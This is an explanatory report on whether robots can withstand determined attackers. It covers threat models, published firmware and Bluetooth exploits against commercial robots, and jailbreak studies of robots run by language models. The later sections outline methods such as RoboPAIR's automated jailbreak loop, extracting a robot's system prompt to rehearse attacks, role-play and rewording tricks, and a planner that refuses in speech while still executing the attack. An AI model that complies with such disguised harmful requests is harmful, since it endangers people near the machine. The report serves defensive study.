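# Can Current Robots Withstand Determined Adversarial Attack?

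## What does it mean for a robot to withstand a determined attacker?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, works out what to do and moves. Its adversarial robustness is how well it keeps to its intended behaviour when someone chooses its inputs or conditions to make it fail. Engineers have long tested robots against dust, glare, wet floors and clumsy users, but those hazards do not change in response to the tests. A determined attacker, by contrast, is a person or group who tries repeatedly, adapts to the defences and spends time or money to succeed.

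Robot makers now equip their machines with language and vision models from the same family that runs chatbots. Researchers call an AI system that perceives and acts through a body, real or simulated, an embodied agent. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out that attacking a chatbot typically produces harmful text or images, while attacking a robot can lead to injury, broken property or a recording from inside someone's home. They also concede that no set of defences will stop a novel attack from a determined adversary. If they are right, "withstand" has to mean something like "hold out against this much effort from this kind of attacker" rather than "never fail", and most of the work is in specifying the effort and the attacker.

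### One command, from voice to motor

When the owner of a household robot says "bring me the cup", the words enter through a microphone or a phone app and travel over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, often to the manufacturer's servers and back. An attacker who steals a password or breaks into the radio link can send other commands or watch the robot's video. Sinha and colleagues note that many models that control robots are too large to run on the robot, so camera images go to a data centre and movement commands come back. An attacker who intercepts that connection could alter the images or the commands.

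The planner comes next. In many research robots, it is a language model that turns a request into steps or code, which other software then carries out. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, describe a planning module that breaks the request down (go to the kitchen, find the cup, grasp it, return) and a translation module that converts the steps into function calls or short programs. An attacker who can talk to the planner may try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Without that access, an attacker may try prompt injection, which hides instructions in something the model perceives, such as a sign on the fridge, so that the model obeys them. This can happen even when the camera and the text reader work perfectly. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*,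 a survey of 58 attack records and 61 defence records, attribute the fault to misplaced authority, because the robot treats instructions found in its surroundings as if they came from its owner.

Perception software finds the cup by turning camera and depth readings into a list of objects and their positions. An attacker can corrupt the reading with an adversarial patch, which is a pattern printed or displayed in the camera's view and computed to make a vision model err. An attacker can also forge the list without touching the sensors. If the list gives the knife's position as the cup's, the planner will follow the owner's request exactly but fetch the knife, and there will be no suspicious words for a filter to catch.

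A learned policy, a neural network trained on examples of movement, then moves the arm. Some newer robots combine planner, perception and policy in one vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. This can remove the written plan that a safety check would have inspected. Whoever supplied the training data or the model file could also have planted a backdoor, behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on later. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because attackers design them to leave normal performance intact.

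The motor controller sits below the policy and turns commands such as "hand ten centimetres left" into electric currents many times a second. The robot's parts exchange messages through middleware, commonly the Robot Operating System (ROS). If nothing checks who sent a message, an attacker who can write to that internal channel can send commands without a cleverly worded prompt.

Finally, safety-rated functions are protective functions, such as an emergency stop or a force limit, that engineers build and certify to work independently of the main control software. A guardrail, by contrast, is a separate check that can block a robot's instructions, plans or actions, and it is often just more software or even another language model. A force limit can keep the arm from crushing a hand, but it can't detect whether the cup holds bleach.

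After each movement the camera takes a new picture and the loop runs again, so errors can compound. A disturbed image shifts the arm a little, which changes the next image. Whether a movement does harm also depends on the robot's surroundings. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person. A filter that checks only the command cannot distinguish these cases.

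### Which robots have which parts

Few robots in use today contain the whole path.

| Kind of robot | What chooses its movements | Where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed industrial arm | A fixed program, written in advance | Widespread in factories |
| Robot vacuum | Mapping and obstacle-avoidance software, usually with a phone app | Widespread in homes |
| Drone | A flight controller, under a pilot or on a preset route | Widespread, civilian and military |
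| Robot dog | A walking controller, usually with a person choosing the direction | On sale, mainly for inspection, security and research |
| Humanoid | Walking and arm controllers, often with a remote operator | Small sales, many pilot projects |
| Self-driving car | Learned perception plus driving software | Paid rides in a limited number of cities |
| Machine run by a language-model planner or VLA | Learned models, from instruction to movement | Mostly laboratories and trials |

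The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, keeps the main statistics. IFR (2026) put the number of working industrial robots worldwide at a record 5 million in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots and almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, compared with about 7,000 full-size humanoids. The service-robot figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry, so they are probably undercounts. According to the same report, most uses of humanoids remain specialised and often need a remote human operator. In the *Foreword* to the previous year's edition, Kraus, Graf and Bregler (2025) called sales of multipurpose robots very limited and mentioned initial practical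 trials.

Most robots that people own have fairly little AI for an attacker to fool, but plenty of ordinary software to break into. The robots that rely most on AI are few and mostly supervised. Self-driving cars are an exception, since they use learned perception and carry paying passengers on public roads. A result about one of these groups does not necessarily apply to another.

### Average failure and worst-case failure

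The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, takes its definition of reliability from an international standard: roughly, an item's ability to do its job without failing, over a set time and in set conditions. A draft standard from ISO/IEC notes that one existing quality model even files robustness under reliability. For robustness against attack that filing would mislead, because the two quantities can come apart completely. As a formula, the unreliability of a robot is an average:

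$$F_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,\ell(x)\,]$$

Here *x* is a situation the robot meets, *D* is the spread of situations that ordinary use produces, and *ℓ(x)* is 1 if the robot behaves unsafely in that situation and 0 if it does not. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over *D*. Adversarial failure replaces chance with choice:

$$F_{\text{adv}}(B) = \max_{a \in A(B)} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,\ell(a(x))\,]$$

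*B* is the attacker's budget of money, time, tries and access. *A(B)* is the set of attacks possible within that budget, and *a(x)* is the situation *x* after attack *a* has altered it. The maximum corresponds to the attack that works best.

Suppose a robot behaves unsafely on one delivery in 100,000, but a certain printed pattern on the table makes its arm swing at the nearest person every time. No ordinary kitchen contains the pattern, so the average failure rate stays at 0.00001, and years of normal use would not reveal the weakness. For an attacker able to find and print the pattern, the adversarial failure rate is 1.

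Nobody can search all of *A(B)*, so testers can report only the result of the best attack they found, which is a lower bound on the true figure.

### Software flaws and model flaws

An ordinary software flaw is a mistake in code or configuration, such as a password that every unit shares. The maker can find it, fix it and send out an update. A learned model can turn a strange image into the wrong movement even when its code runs exactly as written, because the error comes from the network's learned numbers. The maker has no faulty line to correct, and retraining on that one image gives little assurance that the network will handle similar images correctly.

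The review *SoK* (2026) draws a similar division. Robots built on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many tasks, inherit the older security risks of robots and add new ones, such as misread goals and poisoned context. A deployed robot needs protection against both because an attacker needs only one way in. For example, an attacker could use a printed sign to misdirect a well-encrypted robot whose model obeys signs, or bypass a model that no sign can fool by sending commands directly to the motors.

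Researchers have studied attacks on perception and sensors more than attacks on middleware, networks and outside services. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected, 29 involve the first area and only 6 involve the second. Only 2 of their 61 defence records cover the second area. Liu and colleagues warn that these counts measure academic attention, not how often real attacks happen, so the scarcity of research on network attacks is no reason to worry less about them.

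### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

A threat model states those three things. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by much the same criteria, and also by the stage of the system's life at which they happen.

An attacker may want to cause physical harm, to steal data such as video or floor plans, or to stop the robot working. Protecting against one of these goals can help or hinder protection against another. For example, a robot that freezes whenever its software reports uncertainty is harder to use to injure someone but easier to disable. Freezing is also dangerous in itself for a drone in the air or a car on a motorway.

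An attacker's knowledge can range from full knowledge of the model's internals (white-box) to only what they can learn by sending inputs and watching what happens (black-box). Huang and colleagues describe white-box attacks as the best at exposing worst cases but the least practical, since they usually require an insider or a leak. In between, they put a grey-box attacker, who knows which language model the robot uses but cannot reach its low-level controls. A maker who builds on a freely downloadable model loses some of the protection of secrecy, because attackers can practise on their own copy. The labels also vary between papers. Huang and colleagues limit the black-box attacker to voice and text, while Liu and colleagues also let that attacker rearrange objects in the scene, which gives the attacker much more power.

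How far an attack can spread depends on the attacker's access. A remote attacker works over the internet and may reach thousands of robots with almost no extra effort per robot. A nearby attacker has to be within radio range or put something in front of the camera. An attacker with physical access can handle the robot and use its ports and buttons. A supply-chain attacker tampers with training data, model files or components, either before delivery or through an update, and the tampering can stay hidden until a trigger appears.

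### Counting successes, and what persistence does to them

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts or attacked tasks that reach the attacker's goal, under a stated definition of success and number of tries. The definition of success moves the number a lot. Liu and colleagues therefore separate a planning-level rate (P-ASR) from an execution-level rate (E-ASR):

$$\text{P-ASR} = \frac{K_{\text{plan}}}{N} \qquad \text{E-ASR} = \frac{K_{\text{end}}}{N}$$

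*N* is the number of test tasks. *K* labeled "plan" counts the tasks in which the robot's plan meets the attacker's goal, and *K* labeled "end" counts the tasks that end with the world in the state the attacker wanted. If the planner produces the attacker's plan in 80 tasks out of 100 and the robot completes it in 30, the rates are 80% and 30%. The rates differ because objects are out of reach, collision checks stop the robot, or the robot lacks the skill. A paper that reports only that the model complied will overstate the physical danger.

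Neither formula fixes the number of tries per task, and for a determined attacker that number is most of the story. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each try has a *p* = 0.01 chance of success and the attacker makes *n* = 100 tries, the chance that every try fails is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63%, and it rises to about 95% after 300 tries. To keep the overall chance at 1% against an attacker with 100 tries, a designer has to reduce the success rate per try to about one in 10,000.

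Real tries are not independent, so the true chance of a successful attack may be higher or lower than 63%. If one robot in a hundred always falls for the attack and the other ninety-nine never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 tries on a single robot picked at random is also 1%. The chance also falls if the owner notices a few odd episodes and unplugs the machine. It rises if the attacker learns from each failure, and someone who buys the same model of robot can practice in private as often as they like before making one try at the real target. Robots of one model usually run the same software too, so an attack that succeeds once may work on the rest of the fleet. The 63% is therefore better read as a warning that 1% is not a small number than as a forecast.

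### What evidence would settle the question

Showing that a robot cannot withstand a determined attacker is easier than showing that it can. For a given robot and threat model, one attack is enough if other people can repeat it, it works on the real machine with its normal protections on, it causes harm, data theft or a stoppage, and a plausible attacker could afford it. Success in simulation is weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues warn that simulators often idealise vision, physics, communication delays and how safety stops behave. They propose testing at three levels: a standard simulator, then attacks that pass through realistic sensing, then a real robot running its full loop. A result on a commercial product is stronger evidence than one on a laboratory robot. A real incident shows that somebody had both the means and the motive, though the records are often poor.

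Showing that a robot can withstand a determined attacker takes much more evidence than showing that it can't, and the result applies only to a named robot, threat model and budget. The testers would need to know the defences, adapt their attacks to them, and target the ordinary software as well as the models. They would report how often attacks succeed at the execution level, both per try and over the whole campaign. They would also report how well the robot still does its normal work, since a useless robot that refuses every request would otherwise get a perfect score. Liu and colleagues would also measure false stops, delays and whether a guardrail shares a weakness with the model it checks.

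Showing that attacks rarely succeed takes many tests. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failed attempts, and even then the result covers only the kinds of attack tested. Sinha and colleagues describe adversarial testing as standard practice for AI systems but still in its early stages in robotics, so the absence of a published attack on a particular robot is weak evidence that the robot would withstand one.

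## Can attackers take control of robots already on sale?

Researchers have published working attacks on several robots now on sale. Most of these attacks target parts that robots share with other connected devices, rather than the AI. These parts include the Bluetooth service that sets up the robot's Wi-Fi, the phone app and the maker's servers. Researchers usually aim for root access, which is unrestricted control of the robot's computer. An attacker with root access can watch through the cameras, replace programs and send movement commands, although separate limits in the motors may still restrict how the robot moves.

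This kind of work predates the current robots. In 2015 Tamara Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington tampered with the network link between an operator and the Raven II, a laboratory surgical robot, and could disrupt its movements or take it over. In 2017 Davide Quarta and colleagues broke into the controller of an industrial arm in a laboratory and showed that an intruder could make its movements inaccurate. The same year, the security firm IOActive examined more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank and Universal Robots. The firm says it found nearly 50 flaws and demonstrated attacks on collaborative arms, industrial arms meant to work next to people (IOActive, 2026).

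### One key for every robot

Much of the recent evidence concerns one company, Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security firm Alias Robotics, says researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. They are also fairly numerous, with about 5,500 humanoids shipped in 2025 according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

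A new robot has to join its owner's Wi-Fi but usually has no keyboard, so the owner's phone sends it the network's name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. This step is hard to secure because the robot has to accept a message from a device it has never dealt with before. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that Unitree's robots accepted set-up messages from practically anyone nearby. They named the attack UniPwn.

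Unitree encrypted the messages but used the same key in every robot, and Makris had already published that key in July. The set-up software also passed the network name and password to the operating system without checking them for added commands. Someone within Bluetooth range could insert commands that the robot would run as root. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected, because they share firmware, the software built into the machine. The security site BeyondMachines lists four catalogued flaws, with severity scores from 4.7 to 8.2 out of 10.

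Makris told IEEE Spectrum that a simple attack would just restart the robot, and the pair published that attack as a proof of concept. He said an attacker could also do more, such as hide a program that sends out data and blocks updates. The pair also described the flaw as wormable, meaning an infected robot could look for others in Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. This is a reasonable inference because all the robots share one key, but IEEE Spectrum reports no test of it.

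Unitree handled the report badly. The researchers first contacted the company in May 2025, and by July it had stopped answering. On 29 September, nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Makris had also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2. He says they ignored him.

### An audit, and a week with a robot dog

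Makris and Finisterre combined their findings with an audit of the G1 by Alias Robotics. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) report a second shared key, which protects the configuration files of every G1 they compared. They also found that the robot contacted outside servers within seconds of starting up and sent a status report every five minutes. In a ten-minute recording, the reports held battery readings, joint temperatures, the robot's orientation and a list of its running services. They call the G1 a surveillance device but concede that their limited inspection could not confirm that it was covertly collecting sound and video in this way.

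They then installed an AI hacking agent, made by Alias Robotics, on the robot. The agent listed possible routes into Unitree's servers and tried an anonymous login, which the server rejected. The researchers did not run the stronger attempts it had prepared. The test shows that a hijacked robot can serve as a base for attacks on other computers, but not that such attacks would have worked.

The same paper describes the G1's security design as the most mature its authors have seen in a commercial robot. Its industry comparison also credits the G1 with having no hard-coded secrets, which seems to contradict its finding that every unit has the same two keys built in. Alias Robotics sells robot security, so its broad judgements, whether alarming or flattering, deserve some caution. The finding about shared keys is firmer because anyone with two robots can check it.

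The next flaws took little effort to find. Olivier Laflamme and a fellow researcher pooled their money for one Go2 and spent seven days on it. According to *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026), the robot arrived on 24 October 2025 and they found the first serious flaw on 26 October. They had a head start because other hobbyists had already worked out a good deal about the robot, and because they loaded a firmware version that UniPwn could still exploit.

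The first flaw was in the Go2's middleware. The robot's internal programs acted on messages without checking who sent them, so an attacker on the same network could plant a program in the robot. That program ran as root when someone pressed a chosen button on the handheld controller, and it survived restarts. The public record of this flaw, GCVE's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* (2026), marks exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a working demonstration exists but there is no evidence of real attacks.

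Unitree asked the two researchers to repeat the attack on newer firmware, where it failed because that version no longer exposed the messages the attack relied on. The same day, they reached the same faulty code through the ready-made actions stored in the phone app and again gained root access. This second route requires an attacker to alter the app's data, which is harder than joining the network.

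This time, Unitree's staff replied within a day, reproduced both flaws and, on 19 November 2025, opened a security response centre. In February 2026 they released firmware 1.1.13 with a fix. However, Laflamme expects the network flaw to remain in the Go2's education version, because buyers such as laboratories may want the same open access that an attacker wants.

### UniBLEed

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 and published UniBLEed on 27 August 2026. It consists of two separate ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU, the humanoid's education version, with firmware up to 1.5.2. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the first, which requires a connection to the robot's local network but no login. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in the international catalogue.) INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the second, which an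 attacker can start from within Bluetooth range.

The Bluetooth attack used the same set-up service as UniPwn, but it needed more than a published key. A nearby device could ask the G1 for an encrypted copy of the robot's own key, which only Unitree's servers could decrypt. This design is sensible if the servers decrypt the key only for the robot's owner. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that Unitree's service required a valid account but never checked that the account owned the robot. Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) reports that any free account was enough.

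With the key, an attacker could reach the Wi-Fi settings. A memory-handling mistake in the set-up software then let the attacker run commands as root on the computer that controls the robot's walking. The key alone gave access to the robot's settings and communications but not root, and a stranger could not exploit the memory mistake without the key.

This is also why one repair to Unitree's servers stopped the published attack on strangers' robots without owners having to do anything. In July 2026, before Laflamme published, Unitree added the missing ownership check. According to The Hacker News, an attacker now needs either an account bound to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. The repair did not fix the memory mistake.

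Laflamme calls UniBLEed wormable too. He tested the spread with two G1 robots in one room, which can show only that it spreads from one robot to another. A chain would need at least a third robot, and an outbreak would need many vulnerable robots within Bluetooth range of each other. That may happen in a robotics laboratory or a warehouse, but probably not in many other places yet. The spread also depended on Unitree's servers providing the second robot's key, so the July repair breaks the sequence he tested.

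The evidence for the server repair is good, but it is less clear whether the firmware has been fixed. On 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm any fixed version. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the Bluetooth chain, but Laflamme had not checked this himself. The July server repair does not close the local-network route, which never depended on Unitree's servers.

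Laflamme praised Unitree's response, and the company paid him a reward, which Paganini puts at $5,000 and Modern Robotics & A.I. at $6,700. He writes that an attacker could spy through the cameras, tamper with the movement software or switch off collision detection in a machine that weighs about 40 kilograms. He inferred these risks from the access he gained. They are believable because he had root access to the computer that controls walking, but a demonstration in which a hijacked G1 ran into something would be stronger evidence.

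### Other makers

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a rugged robot dog that armed forces and security teams use, has had similar flaws to Unitree's robots. In October 2025, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) described three. The worst let an attacker record the traffic between the robot and its control tablet, imitate the tablet and take full control, over either Wi-Fi or the mobile phone network. Nine months later, a second advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), described three more in a newer version of the controller app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw let an attacker on the network disconnect the real operator and keep them from regaining control. When it published each advisory, INCIBE knew of no fix.

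Factory arms have the same kind of weakness but are usually better protected. TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* describes a 2026 flaw in the software of Universal Robots' collaborative arms, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker who could reach one service on the arm's controller could run commands without logging in. The service has to be switched on, and company firewalls normally keep outsiders away from it, so a realistic attack would start by breaking into another computer on the factory network. Universal Robots has released a fix, which each factory must install.

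With robot vacuums, the weak point has often been the maker's cloud service. Each Shark vacuum carries a digital certificate, a file that proves its identity to the servers. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 found that a certificate taken from one vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same server region, because the servers verified a vacuum's identity but did not limit what it could do. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that he bought two vacuums and took control of the second, gaining access to its home map, its Wi-Fi password and, on models with a camera, the live picture.

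*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region over 24 hours, and that about 674,000 devices answered a probe linked to the command feature. The second figure is closer to a count of vacuums that might have been exposed than of vacuums hacked, and tokay0 took control only of his own. He told the maker, SharkNinja, about the flaw on 1 March 2026, but Tom's Hardware still described it as unpatched when he published his method. Rogerson dates the repair to 20 July. SharkNinja then told Vacuum Wars that it had completely addressed the problem (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026).

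| Robot and flaw | What the attacker needs | Robots tested | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, B2, G1, H1: UniPwn (2025) | Bluetooth range | Number not public | Maker announced fixes in September 2025 |
| Unitree Go2 (2026) | The same network, or the phone app's data | 1 | Update available; network flaw likely to stay in the education version |
| Unitree G1 EDU: UniBLEed (2026) | Bluetooth range, or the same network | 2 | Server repaired; firmware fix unverified |
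| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 (2025 and 2026) | Varies: the robot's network, its radio traffic or its ports | Number not public | No fix known when INCIBE published |
| Universal Robots arms (2026) | The factory network | Number not public | Update available |
| Shark vacuums (2026) | A certificate from one vacuum | 2 | Server repaired |

Robots of the same model usually share their software, so the small numbers in the third column are less of a problem than they would be in a medical trial. They are more of a problem for claims about spread, reliability or physical harm, which also depend on distance, timing and surroundings.

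### What a count of flaws can show

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first analysis, with data up to 16 November. Of 255 records specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group had confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. The group judged that 81 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety, and stresses that this is its own assessment rather than a record of attacks.

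These figures count flaws, not robots, so they don't show that two thirds of robots are open to strangers or that half will stay that way. A popular model that researchers have taken apart many times can account for dozens of records, while an obscure model that nobody has examined has none and may be less secure. Researchers also prefer cheap robots that they can buy, as Mayoral-Vilches said of Unitree, and they probably prefer wireless flaws, which make a more impressive report than flaws that require physical access. Only 8 of the 1,134 assessed records in the whole database, which includes drones and AI software, require someone to touch the hardware, but I doubt that robots have so few flaws of that kind.

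"Over a network" also covers very different situations. It includes the Universal Robots flaw, for example, though most of those arms sit behind a firewall. Flaws with "no confirmed fix" may also have been fixed. The G1 firmware of September 2026 may well work, but it can't be counted as a confirmed fix until someone checks it. If all 127 confirmed fixes are real, the true share of fixed flaws could be anywhere from 49.8% to 100%. The gap between robots and AI software may partly reflect better record-keeping for AI software, since many AI tools are open-source projects whose repairs anyone can look up.

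The people behind the count also have a commercial interest in it. The Community's own description on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, names researchers from the security firm VicOne as organisers of its hacking village. VicOne sells security for robots and cars, and its *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the Community vendor-neutral. An earlier catalogue, presented in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019), also came out of a robot security firm. Commercial interest is a reason to distrust loose totals, though it does not make the individual records false, and few others have collected them. For example, VicOne's count of more than 20 "incidents and vulnerability disclosures" in 18 months combines break-ins with laboratory findings.

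### Real intrusions

In the clearest malicious case, intruders took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities in May 2024 and shouted racist abuse at the owners through the speakers, Australia's ABC News reported that October. Ecovacs blamed passwords leaked from other services, but its robots also had technical flaws. GCVE's *ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums static BLE GATT encryption key* describes a Bluetooth key shared by the company's machines, much like Unitree's. A US government advisory in the same catalogue warns that an attacker could combine flaws to take complete control. Those records don't link the flaws to the 2024 intrusions, and leaked passwords explain break-ins in distant cities at least as well as a Bluetooth attack does.

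In early 2026 the owner of a DJI Romo robot vacuum accidentally gained access to roughly 7,000 others in more than 20 countries, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He wanted to drive his own vacuum with a video game controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. The servers accepted his vacuum's access token for the other vacuums too. He meant no harm, but the vacuums were in strangers' homes, so the case falls somewhere between a demonstration and an attack.

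Public sources report only demonstrations of the Unitree, Ghost Robotics, Universal Robots and Shark flaws. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) notes that the Bluetooth flaw in UniBLEed was not on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. INCIBE marks the Vision 60 flaws as unexploited, TechRadar mentions no known attack on the Universal Robots arms, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw.

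This is mildly reassuring, and may mean that criminals see little profit in robots so far compared with stealing data from ordinary computers. But the Ecovacs owners found out because the intruders shouted at them. If someone quietly watched through a vacuum's camera, the owner would have nothing to report, and few households could examine the machine afterwards. The record therefore shows that malicious takeovers happen, but provides little evidence of how often.

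### Are these just ordinary bugs?

Many security experts would not be surprised by this. Commenting on the Romo case in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*, Schneier (2026) wrote that connected devices are "horribly insecure, but we already knew that." On this view, shared keys and missing ownership checks are old mistakes with known fixes, and they are not specific to robots. A maker with a competent security team would stop making such mistakes, much as phone and browser makers have become better at avoiding them.

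The individual cases mostly support this. Paganini points out that UniBLEed required no exotic tools and ended in a type of memory error decades older than humanoid robots. SharkNinja and Unitree each closed a serious security hole on their own servers, without waiting for owners to install anything. Neither company had to retrain a model or remove a useful function. Mayoral-Vilches also advised Unitree users to switch off Bluetooth and keep their robots on a separate Wi-Fi network.

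The product lines support it less well. Within about a year, researchers found UniPwn, the two Go2 flaws and the two UniBLEed routes in Unitree robots. UniPwn and UniBLEed both used the Bluetooth set-up service. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that weak encryption of firmware updates appeared to affect every model Unitree offered in February 2026, although nobody had publicly shown how to deliver a tampered update to a robot. The number of known flaws in the Vision 60 rose from three to six in nine months. When one bug is fixed, a determined attacker can use the next, provided it turns up before their time or money runs out.

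This pattern arises partly because each published flaw draws more researchers to the same cheap robots and gives them a head start, as UniPwn did for Laflamme. Security can also improve while researchers keep finding flaws. UniPwn needed one key that worked on every robot, whereas the Bluetooth route in UniBLEed took months of work and a chain of separate faults. Unitree also went from ignoring researchers to paying them. The G1 has probably become harder to attack, but in 2026 one researcher could still do it in about three months, on a robot that Paganini prices at $20,000.

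## Can robots that follow spoken or written instructions be tricked into causing harm?

An attacker may be able to get a harmful plan from a robot's language-model planner just by asking for one. The planner's output depends on what the user says, on nearby signs and voices, and on the examples used to train the model. An attacker who controls any of these can try to cause a harmful plan without changing the robot's software.

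Researchers have tricked these robots into causing harm many times, though mostly in simulators and laboratories, and often with models that are now a year or two old. In reporting success rates, they sometimes count plans and sometimes completed movements.

### When the user is the attacker

The planners in these studies refused most harmful requests when the researchers made them plainly. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for wordings that get past the refusal. Its method, RoboPAIR, runs four language models in a loop. An attacker model writes a request that disguises a harmful action, for example as a scene in a film. The target, which is the robot's planner or a stand-in for it, answers with a plan or code. A judge model and a syntax checker each score the answer from 1 to 10, the judge on how fully it complies with the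 harmful request and the syntax checker on whether the robot could run it. The attacker model then gets the answer and both scores and tries again. The loop ends when both scores reach 10, or after ten rounds.

RoboPAIR includes the syntax checker because a robot does nothing when it receives a command it doesn't recognize. PAIR, an older attack on chatbots, uses the same loop without the checker. Against robots, PAIR often produced code that called functions the robot didn't have, such as one for detonating a bomb. A chatbot that writes such code has arguably failed already, but the code has no effect on the robot. RoboPAIR checks each answer against the robot's real list of functions and also gives the attacker model that list at the start, so the comparison with PAIR measures the combined effect of both changes.

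| Target | Planner | What counted as success | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a driving model | A fine-tuned open model | A written plan for a dangerous manoeuvre | 9 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled research robot | GPT-4o | The robot carried out steps towards the harmful goal | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog | Probably GPT-3.5 | The robot physically did what the attacker asked | 17 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

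Plain requests worked in 9 of 105 tries. If the 35 tries on each target were independent, a perfect score would mean, with 95% confidence, that RoboPAIR's true success rate on that target was above about 92%. The tries weren't really independent, because each target got the same seven harmful tasks five times each, but the attack clearly worked on these planners.

The perfect scores are a less clear measure of physical harm. Dolphins wrote plans based on short driving videos, and no car moved. In one Jackal test, the robot named a spot beside a person at a desk as the best place for an imaginary bomb, so the harm was in the answer rather than in any movement. The Go2 did move, but its "bomb delivery" was to walk forward one metre and sit down, which is harmless unless the robot is carrying a bomb.

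A much cruder trick shows the same problem more clearly. After the Go2 refused a harmful request, the researchers asked for the same movements without mentioning the harm, and the robot obeyed in 34 of 35 tries. Robey and colleagues count this as a jailbreak because the earlier request was still in the model's memory. A robot dog that walks forward when told to is arguably doing its job, and they partly agree, concluding that safety training for robots has to depend on the situation. But no amount of refusal training will be enough if harm depends on information the planner doesn't have.

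In another test on the Go2, the researchers read out commands that made the robot dog switch off its obstacle avoidance and walk forward, so it would collide with anything in its path. The Go2 is a commercial product, and this result is harder to dismiss because the danger didn't depend on an imaginary bomb.

The Go2 attack also shows how an attacker can practise in private. The researchers got the robot to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions from its maker, by asking for it repeatedly. They then ran RoboPAIR against OpenAI's models, giving them the same instructions, and read the requests that worked aloud into the robot's phone app. The failed attempts never reached the robot, so an owner or maker watching for odd requests would have seen little.

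The jailbreak probably adds little for an owner who wants to hurt somebody, because anyone with the phone app can usually steer the robot dog by hand. It matters more where people are allowed to talk to the robot but not to control it fully, as in a shop or a hospital, or where a stranger who has hijacked an account can give the robot instructions as if they were the owner.

### A refusal that doesn't stop the arm

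*BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a weaker attacker, who can only speak to the robot and runs no automated search. The attacks exploit three weaknesses. Role-play can bypass the model's safety training. Rewording a request can hide the harm in it. For example, a planner that refuses to poison someone may agree to put a named substance in the person's mouth. The third weakness, and the one most specific to robots, is that the model can refuse a request in words while its plan to carry it out goes ahead.

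A robot can refuse an instruction aloud and still carry it out, because its planner usually sends speech to the loudspeaker and actions to the motor controller in separate fields. In one example, the researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo to attack a person with a knife. The speech field contained an apology and a refusal, but the action field still listed the movement.

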